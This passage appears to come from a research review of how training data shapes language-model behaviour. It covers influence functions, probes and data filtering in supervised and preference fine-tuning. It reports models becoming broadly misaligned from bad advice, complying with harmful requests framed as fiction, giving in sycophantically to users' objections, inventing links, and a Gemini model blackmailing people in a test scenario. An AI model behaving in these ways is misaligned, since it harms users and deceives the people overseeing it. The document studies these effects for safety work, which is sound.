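Every example in the dataset is wrong career advice, but the examples did not carry equal weight. When the researchers removed 20% of them, the choice of which ones to remove made a difference of nearly 15 percentage points in the misalignment rate. The difference was larger when they sorted the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on one group at a time. The most influential group produced a rate about 20 points above that of a random group of the same size, and the least influential group produced a rate about 20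 points below it. Misalignment mostly rose from group to group in between, so the scores also distinguished examples in the middle of the ranking.

A model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned, yet removing those examples from the full dataset made misalignment worse. The same example can apparently make a well-behaved model worse but limit misalignment in a model that is also learning from more extreme examples.

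One of the most influential examples told a person returning to work after three years to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. According to the persona account, this makes sense because a careless adviser might well suggest the beginners' course, whereas the undercover story points to someone who doesn't want to help. The researchers themselves found no convincing explanation. Influence correlated moderately with an AI judge's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by those ratings changed the model less than selecting them by influence.

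General harmfulness was a weaker guide too. WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, correctly rated all the examples as harmful. Removing the 20% it considered most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the 20% it considered least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. In another test, half the advice was good. WildGuard distinguished the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, better than EK-FAC did. But removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest, even though fewer of EK-FAC's were bad advice.

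A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, did not cause substantial misalignment. With 16 examples per batch, that pass contained only about four updates. The researchers normally raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, so if they did the same here, training ended before the rate reached its full value. When they repeated the examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any. This fits the evidence that repetition can compensate for a lack of distinct examples, but it also suggests that repeating the least influential examples has little effect.

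The model trained on the least influential 20% also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad answers to just under 80% of career questions instead of about 95%. Its broad misalignment may therefore have been weaker partly because it had learned less from those examples in general.

The rankings also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds, its rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and sometimes correlated negatively for the other two datasets. Other models' rankings usually still worked for filtering Olmo's data, but less well than Olmo's own. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse the result for every model.

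Kowal and colleagues found similar inequality in four other datasets, each with equal parts harmful and ordinary examples. Training Qwen2.5-7B on an insecure-code dataset gave it a malice score of about 1 out of 100, but training it on only the most influential examples raised the score to about 10.

The results from Paulo and colleagues show that the number of examples can be a misleading guide to their influence, even when all the examples have the same label. They don't show that rare examples are the influential ones, because Paulo and colleagues didn't compare common and rare kinds of bad advice. They also scored examples by the direction of their gradients and ignored the gradients' size.

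### Attribution in real preference data

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and the harmful data was mostly artificial. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026), published with the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. It compares Olmo 2 7B before and after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt also asked for "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time.

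To find the responsible preference pairs, they collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed in this way. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the harmful answer, then averaged the 150 differences to make a probe. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how similar this difference was to the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

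Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%, with a small loss of accuracy on maths problems. A swap removes a push towards compliance and adds one towards refusal, so if the effects of pairs simply added up, it would cut the rate by twice as much as removal. The cut was only about a quarter larger, though a full doubling was impossible because the rate can't fall by more than 100%.

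The model had learned to comply with harmful requests even though the dataset also contained some pairs that favoured refusing them. A developer who checked only whether the dataset included such pairs could have missed the problem.

The answers came from 20 models. Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair containing an answer from any of four models, which cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. But different ranking methods gave different sets of four, so the result doesn't prove that only those four caused the behaviour.

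Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The probe was the most effective of the three when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two did better with the smallest removal. Filtering and swapping both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The main test used 120 prompts in one format, so the results describe a narrow behaviour, not the model's honesty or kindness in general.

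The influence formula needs little change for reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's loss on a training pair as L and its loss on a small set of trusted pairs as f. A training pair with positive influence makes the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

They tested this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour a longer answer, and in another, they reversed 4.17% to favour a more sycophantic one. Influence scores ranked a reversed pair above an unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. The result fell to 62% when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset.

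Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels, looking for pairs where labellers had favoured length over quality. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged another 38 of the suspicious pairs to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties, so deleting all 100 would remove many good examples.

Some of those could be rare examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that during training, mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Both contradict what the model would predict from the rest of the data. A pair that favours a long answer may be mislabeled, or it may be one of the few about a subject that needs a long answer. If the trusted pairs all favour short answers, the formula will penalise it either way. A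 pair that reflects a minority preference can also get a harmful influence score simply because the people who labeled the trusted pairs had a different preference.

Pruning preference data has had modest results so far. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised its accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Gradient similarity was no better than chance at finding the harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding the helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful lowered the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful lowered it only to about 56%. The two methods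 hardly agreed on which pairs were most helpful.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that training on pairs of medium influence worked better than training on pairs of small or large influence. It also treats a pair's quality as dependent on the model, which agrees with Paulo and colleagues' finding that models rank the same advice differently.

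### From single examples to whole groups

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating linearly from the effect of giving it slightly less weight. This is often reasonable for one example among thousands. In the ridge example, the estimate for a rare example was 0.025, and the true effect was 0.026. Adding up the estimates for a whole group was less accurate. It gave 0.25 for the rare examples, half the true effect of 0.50, and 0.0099 for the common examples, a hundredth of the true effect of 0.99.

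Redundancy causes that error. Deleting 495 of the 990 common examples lowers their weight only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the other 495 teach the same thing. Removing any one example changes little while the rest remain, so individual scores don't measure the effect of removing them all. For example, two nearly identical preference pairs about grief can each have a low score even if removing both would make the model stop being honest with grieving users.

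Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that influence estimates for groups often had large errors but still correlated well with the true effects across many types of groups and several real datasets. A developer could then use the estimates to help decide which of two groups matters more, even if they were far off on how much either one mattered. Their theoretical analysis showed that the correlation doesn't hold in general. It fails in the ridge example, where the rare group has the larger summed estimate but deleting the common group has the larger effect.

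*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposes a second-order estimate for groups, which also accounts for how the removed examples interact. In linear models, it matched the true effects more closely. In the ridge example, a second-order term raises the estimate for the rare group from 0.25 to 0.375, much closer to the true effect of 0.50. The estimate for the common group rises only from 0.0099 to about 0.02, still far below the true effect of 0.99. The correction is most useful for groups that are small compared with everything else holding the weight in place.

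Attribution that works for one behaviour may not work for another, and it has failed in some tests on sycophancy and on general assistant traits. The only reliable check is to change the data and retrain. A good check, like the one by Paulo and colleagues, also removes the same number of examples at random for comparison, repeats each run with several seeds, and tests whether fewer training updates could explain the result.

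However, researchers can't confirm every position in a ranking by retraining, because removing one example from thousands usually changes a model less than using a different random seed does. They can show that the top 20% of a list matters more than the bottom 20%, but they usually can't tell whether the first example matters more than the tenth.

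## What in a preference pair teaches the value?

Retraining without a pair can show how much that pair mattered, but not what the model learned from it. Suppose both answers in each of the 100 grief pairs admit that an earlier visit to the vet might have helped, and the labelers chose the warmer one. The dataset then contains 200 honest answers to grieving users, yet DPO would mostly teach the model warmth, because its loss depends on the margin between the two answers in a pair. Whatever the answers share tends to cancel out, and an identical opening cancels exactly.

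### The same answers can teach opposite lessons

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a trait that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of it in different ways on answers with two or three headings.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
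|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, with three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Reversing the preference changed only the labels, not the prompts or answers. The two datasets therefore had the same number of headings, topics and pairs, but the model trained on one made almost every word a heading, while the model trained on the other nearly stopped using headings. When both answers in a pair had three headings, training changed almost nothing.

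The jump to 81 also suggests that training can overshoot. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. Always labeling the slightly franker answer about a dead pet as better might likewise produce a model that is blunter than any answer in the data.

General quality followed the same pattern. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model, on 11 standard tests. Tülu 3 started from the same point but learned from much stronger models' answers, which GPT-4o had judged. Since the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' data came from a model no stronger than the one being trained, the improvement must have come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

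Common words are a good example of content that cancels out. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They found that 69 distinct tokens (mostly words like "the" and "and", punctuation, and formatting marks) made up 55.1% of the text in the answers and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two answers in a pair.

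To see how much these tokens reveal about people's preferences, the researchers gave an existing reward model edited versions of the answers and compared its choices with the original human labels.

| Text given to the reward model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 67.8% |
| Only the frequent tokens | 51.7% |
| Everything except the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Answers with as many random tokens removed | 56.7% |

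The frequent tokens alone did barely better than chance, and deleting them did less harm than deleting the same number of tokens at random. Saini and colleagues then left the frequent tokens out of the DPO margin but kept them in the text the model reads. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.7% with standard DPO to 52.8%. For values, the method would need care with short words that reverse a meaning. "Not" isn't among the function words they list, but if it were common enough in a dataset, the mask would remove the one word that separates an honest answer about the cat from a false one.

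The model may also learn from a difference between the answers that the developer did not intend. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 maths problems, covering every combination of right and wrong answers. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter model scored about 71.1% on maths tests. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, but all four sets raised it, including the one that trained the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. The differences are only a point or two, so the evidence that correctness matters less than expected is stronger than the evidence for what matters instead.

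They also had a language model rate the reasoning in each answer and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. Training on the top 5,000 pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. A wider gap isn't always better for safety, though. *More is Less* (2025) compares ways of generating preference pairs and reports that models resisted attacks best when a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones moderately well. If the two are too easy to tell apart, as can happen when a different model writes the chosen answers, the trained model can fit the pairs by copying superficial style.

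### When both answers express the same values

Bhatia and colleagues asked models their 550 questions at many points during post-training. They started with pretrained Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). They then trained each model with SFT on either WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of about 52,000 everyday tasks.

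SFT changed the models' stances quickly. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in stance were unintended.

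The researchers then continued training on about 61,000 preference pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback.

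| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The size of these changes depends on the algorithm, though Bhatia and colleagues call them minimal. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate action is about 70% as large as the SFT shift they describe as strong. DPO also had a larger effect than its figures suggest, because it mainly made neutral answers rarer, by 0.10 to 0.13, and most of that share went to opposition on immigration and climate. Still, training on tens of thousands of preference pairs generally moved the models less than SFT had.

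The researchers suspected that the data was the cause, since the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets mostly take the same stance. To test this, they took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from those datasets and had another model write two new answers to each, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the new dataset, marking the supporting answers as chosen in one and the opposing answers as chosen in the other.

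With these pairs, DPO shifted the smaller Llama's stance substantially in either direction. Its support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the supporting answers were chosen, and its opposition rose by 0.46 when the opposing ones were. For abortion, the figures were 0.84 and 0.90. So preference training can override what SFT taught if the two answers in a pair differ in the value they express.

There were exceptions. Training the model to prefer answers written to support racism slightly lowered its support for racism. PPO hardly changed this model's stances, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty, although in another of their experiments PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42. SimPO, which had moved stances most on UltraFeedback, moved them less than DPO here and barely increased opposition on any topic. How much a model learns from preference pairs therefore depends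 on the algorithm and the model's starting point, as well as on how far apart the answers are in values.

The comparison with UltraFeedback doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gap, because the share of relevant pairs rose too. All of the new pairs concern the 11 topics, whereas the original datasets also contain tens of thousands of pairs about other things. Mixing the new pairs into the original data would separate the two effects. Reversing the labels was a cleaner test because it kept the same topics and the same set of answers.

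Real people's preferences can also be about values but mostly teach a model manner. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries and the source of Bhatia and colleagues' test questions. The participants held conversations about their own values, controversial subjects, and anything else they liked. Two years later, 530 of them compared the fine-tuned models with the original, without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned ones.

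On scales from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user (for example, by claiming shared experiences), and 0.11 points lower for being opinionated. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The shifts were modest, and the study didn't measure the models' stances on particular issues, which may also have changed. But a developer looking only at the conversation topics would have had no reason to expect more sycophancy.

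### A lesson that no pair shows on its own

In the experiments with headings and stances, a reader could have seen what the pairs taught by comparing the answers in a few of them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues describe a lesson that careful reading would miss. They studied how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

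Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. Yet the DPO data seems to contain no examples of this behaviour. A search of the 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user typically wanted the model to add something it had missed, and both answers added it.

The pairs didn't reward agreement in general either. A language model judged that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Judging by these counts alone, the dataset would seem to slightly discourage sycophancy.

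The explanation appears to be which models wrote the answers. For almost half of the pairs, the developers of Olmo 3 had followed Geng and colleagues' recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B writing every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the trained model's rate of giving in reached 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below where it had started.

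The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why this could happen. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers, y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂)p_R(y₁)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model would write a given answer, and r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. The score that best explains the labels is therefore high for anything C is likelier to write than R. For giving in to an objection, the log-ratio is about log 22.5, or 3.1, and swapping the labels makes it −3.1. No pair has to show the behaviour, provided that the trained model generalizes from how C writes about code or recipes to how C would respond to an objection.

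Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers in the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families. The log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so some of this correlation could come from the gap in capability between the teachers. Swapping the labels doesn't settle this, because it reverses every difference between the teachers at once.

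Further tests support the idea that the contrast matters more than the chosen answers. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other algorithms that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Tülu 3's original DPO data, with answers from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

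Such a lesson is a diffuse signal, spread over many examples that each show it only faintly. Blank and colleagues tried to find its source with the kind of probe that had traced harmful compliance in Olmo 2, but removing the 60,000 pairs the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. They also selected 25,000 pairs by measuring how much an instruction to be sycophantic would raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, those pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones did.

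Sycophancy still increased steadily with the number of randomly selected pairs, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to match the official DPO model. That is thousands of times more than the 18 examples that gave a model an obvious trait through SFT. When a signal is diffuse, the relevant count is all the pairs that share the same slight contrast, whatever their topics.

This complicates the case of 100 grief pairs among 9,900 others. If a more sycophantic model wrote all the chosen answers about code and recipes, those pairs could make the trained model more likely to abandon the truth when a user is upset, even though they look irrelevant to honesty. On the persona account, each pair would be weak evidence about who is speaking, but there would be a great many of them. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on factual multiple-choice questions,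 so we don't know whether a value like honesty with grieving users would erode in the same way.

### Reading a dataset's lessons before training

If a model learns mainly from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, a developer could try to measure that contrast before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) measure it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. They ran it on Dolci, the dataset used for Olmo 3, and recorded which features were more active in the chosen answers and which in the rejected ones.

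They grouped similar features and similar pairs together. For each group of pairs k and group of features m, they then calculated

Δ = (average contrast along m within k) − (average contrast along m in all other pairs)

Subtracting the average of the other pairs matters because chosen answers are often longer and so activate more features of every kind. A large positive Δ means the labels favour the concept more on this type of pair than on others. For example, if prompts about self-harm had a strongly negative Δ for refusal, the dataset would be rewarding compliance where a developer wouldn't want it.

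To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes matched the observed ones closely across the whole dataset, with an R² of 0.9, but less closely for particular types of prompt, where R² was 0.58. They attribute the difference partly to rarity, because many of these groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The number of pairs evidently still matters when the contrast is clear. The check also used prompts from Dolci, so it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves with unfamiliar ones.

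The most serious problem they predicted was a loss of safety. In some Dolci pairs, the user presents a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same research, gives the example of a user who wants a thriller to describe an illegally modified automatic handgun. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards. On standard tests, DPO made models comply with more harmful requests, though it also made them refuse fewer harmless ones.

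Goodfire sells tools based on this method and has an interest in finding such problems, but the dataset's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), accepts the result. Ai2 (2026) writes that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that the researchers traced part of the change to individual pairs. A developer who counted prompts about dangerous subjects would probably have classified those pairs as safety data, even though they taught the model to be less safe.

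One remedy changes the reward and leaves the data alone. If s is a score for how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, such as complying with a harmful request, training can use

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the correction. Of the methods Bhalla and colleagues tried, this was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It worked less well for lessons tied to one kind of prompt. After DPO, for instance, the model added many more links when users asked for help with sensitive problems, and almost all of them were invented. The correction reduced the number of links but didn't bring it back to the level before DPO. The model had learned what a helpful answer looks like to a rater.

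The findings of Bhalla and colleagues and those of Blank and colleagues seem to conflict on sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci made the model flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, but barely changed its scores on general sycophancy tests, which were already high after SFT. The choice of model is unlikely to explain this, since Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy more than double when they trained another Llama-based model on the same data. The tests differ more than the models do. Praising a strange theory of physics and abandoning a correct answer under pressure are separate behaviours, and a dataset can teach one through a few hundred pairs that show it clearly and the other through a slight difference between the chosen and rejected responses in most of the remaining pairs.

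## Why does deleting the examples of a trait often leave the trait in place?

Xiao and Aranguri reduced one harmful behaviour in Olmo 2 by deleting the training examples that plainly showed it and training again. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried this on seven broader traits of Olmo 3, and for six of them it worked little better than deleting examples at random.

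### Seven traits and 25,000 examples

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training. In this stage, between pretraining and post-training, the model is trained on another 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data that kept the same mix of material. To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

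They chose seven behaviours that differed between the starting model and the fine-tuned one:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

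The political leanings are the closest to values, while bold type is purely stylistic. The researchers wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

They then used four methods to rank all the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour: EK-FAC, a probe of the model's internal activity, a comparison of how fine-tuning had changed that activity, and an AI judge (Gemini 3 Flash) that read every example. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% of examples, and later the top 25%, and retrained from the same starting point. For comparison, they also retrained after deleting an equal number of random examples.

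Deleting the top 10% did no better than random deletion for any behaviour except refusal, and deleting 25% gave broadly the same result. The one apparent success, the probe's ranking for ethical frameworks, came from a failed training run whose model scored like the starting model on every other behaviour too. For both-sides answers, the researchers also deleted progressively more of the data, following the judge's ranking, but the behaviour declined no faster than with random deletion.

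The clearest case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase any less. However, examples were deleted according to their rankings, so some of the 50 may have remained. The judge was also instructed to disregard an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. Searching for the phrase and deleting every match would have been a stricter test.

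Rosser and Lee also edited the data instead of deleting it. They removed every bold mark, but the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. This is the hardest of their results to explain, because fine-tuning can easily change formatting, as it did with headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. The amount of bold text in each answer might still have fallen, since the measure only recorded whether an answer had any. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

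Another experiment trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, although bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker. Coding problems rarely call for comfort or a political opinion, so the model probably did not learn these behaviours from explicit examples.

### When deletion works

Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had most strongly linked to refusal, the model began to refuse, and did so more than a model trained on everything except the top 10%. Removing these examples weakens refusal and adding them restores it, as we would expect if a recognisable part of the data teaches the model to refuse.

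To check that their methods could work, the researchers built a dataset with a known cause of misalignment by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. They then used each ranking to delete half of the mixture, retrained the model, and measured broad misalignment.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to delete | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
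| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice, and the 163 examples it missed were too few to produce any misaligned answers in the test. EK-FAC left fewer financial examples in the data than the activity method did, but the resulting model showed twice as much misalignment, so the number of examples left doesn't fully explain the results. The bad examples EK-FAC missed may have been more influential, though part of the gap could be chance.

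This control shows that the judge and the probe can find a concentrated cause. But the researchers deleted half the data, compared with 10% or 25% in the main experiment. Deleting 10% of the mixture would have left at least 4,800 pieces of risky advice, which might have been enough to teach the trait. Paulo and colleagues had this problem when they deleted the most influential fifth of their career advice, because a random 5% was enough to produce the full effect. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference. Deletion can therefore fail even when every example of a trait is easy to recognise, because the examples left are enough to teach it.

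### A diffuse signal or an existing persona

That kind of redundancy can't explain why "your feelings are valid" persisted, since it had only about 50 explicit examples to begin with. Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The model may learn the behaviour from a signal spread across the fine-tuning data, as Olmo 3 learned sycophancy from ordinary preference pairs. Or the starting model may already have an assistant persona that includes the behaviour, in which case almost any assistant data could bring it out.

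A trait is hard to delete when its signal is spread across many examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the 25,000 examples pushes the model towards validating feelings by 1 unit, except for 50 explicit ones that push it by 20 units each. If the effects add up, the explicit examples contribute 1,000 of the 25,950 units, so deleting all 50 removes less than 4% of the push. Deleting the 2,500 strongest examples removes about 13%, compared with about 10% for a random 2,500. A test with 100 questions could easily miss that difference.

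If the persona explanation is right, the starting model should already show these behaviours whenever it acts as an assistant. It usually didn't act as one, since only 14.5% of its answers were usable, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with "Okay, ", which is how it often began when it did act as an assistant. In a separate analysis, they counted only its usable answers. Both changes brought its scores closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap disappeared for some behaviours but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

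They also took answers from the official SFT model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the starting model continue them. This again suggested that most of the behaviours were present before SFT, but that SFT had taught refusal and the validation of feelings. Validation is a problem for a simple version of the persona explanation, because the model seems to have learned it during SFT, yet deleting the examples ranked as most responsible for it did not remove it. A signal spread across many examples would explain both results better.

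Mid-training complicates the comparison, because its data included Tülu 3, an earlier post-training collection that Olmo's developers reused in the SFT data. The model may have already seen examples similar to the ones deleted from the SFT data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of their experiments from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) made before mid-training. This model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and "Okay, " did not help. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, but then it showed mostly the same behaviours.

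The researchers repeated the deletions for both-sides answers and for validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings when they deleted 10% of the data, but still not as well as they had expected. Models with weaker versions of these behaviours were often worse assistants overall, which may account for part of the improvement. Training on a single subject reproduced less of the full model's behaviour than it had after mid-training.

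Both explanations are probably partly right, because the results fall between their predictions. If a persona formed in mid-training were the whole explanation, filtering should have been effective when training started from the earlier checkpoint. If the SFT data taught everything through a diffuse signal, the choice of checkpoint should have mattered little. Pretraining may also supply a weaker version of the persona. The two explanations can even describe the same process, because 25,000 ordinary helpful answers would be a diffuse signal under the persona explanation too.

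Rosser and Lee approximated the official SFT model with one that used less compute, training it with LoRA on 1% of the data. The official model gives usable answers 98% of the time, about twice as often as theirs. LoRA on so little data may mostly bring out existing behaviour, whereas training all the weights on the full dataset could teach more new behaviour. If so, deleting the right examples from the full dataset might have a larger effect.

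### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) investigates the source of two habits of the finished Gemini model, which often doubted that the year was really 2026 and blackmailed people in an artificial test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, keeping the prompts the same but changing which model wrote the answers. Both habits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared with the answers supplied with Olmo's data, which came from other models.

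They then changed small parts of the data. On 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's answer or the one in Olmo's data mentioned a date. Using the Olmo answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and the Olmo answers for the rest was enough to cause the confusion. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

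Examples that make up 5% to 7% of the data can therefore be enough to cause a habit, and replacing their answers can remove it, even though deleting the examples changes almost nothing. Once the date examples are gone, the model has no direct examples of how to treat dates, so it may generalize from the rest of Gemini's answers. Google DeepMind's researchers don't know whether that happens because the model infers a persona or because the other answers contain milder forms of the habit. The simplest persona explanation, that the model learns a single Gemini character with all its traits, doesn't fit well because a third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

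In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting and rewriting training examples chosen by influence functions. Their main test was whether a model declines to answer questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as when AI will take over the world. They selected 2.5% of the SFT data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers so that they declined made the trained models decline more often, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models decline less often. Both kinds of rewriting worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

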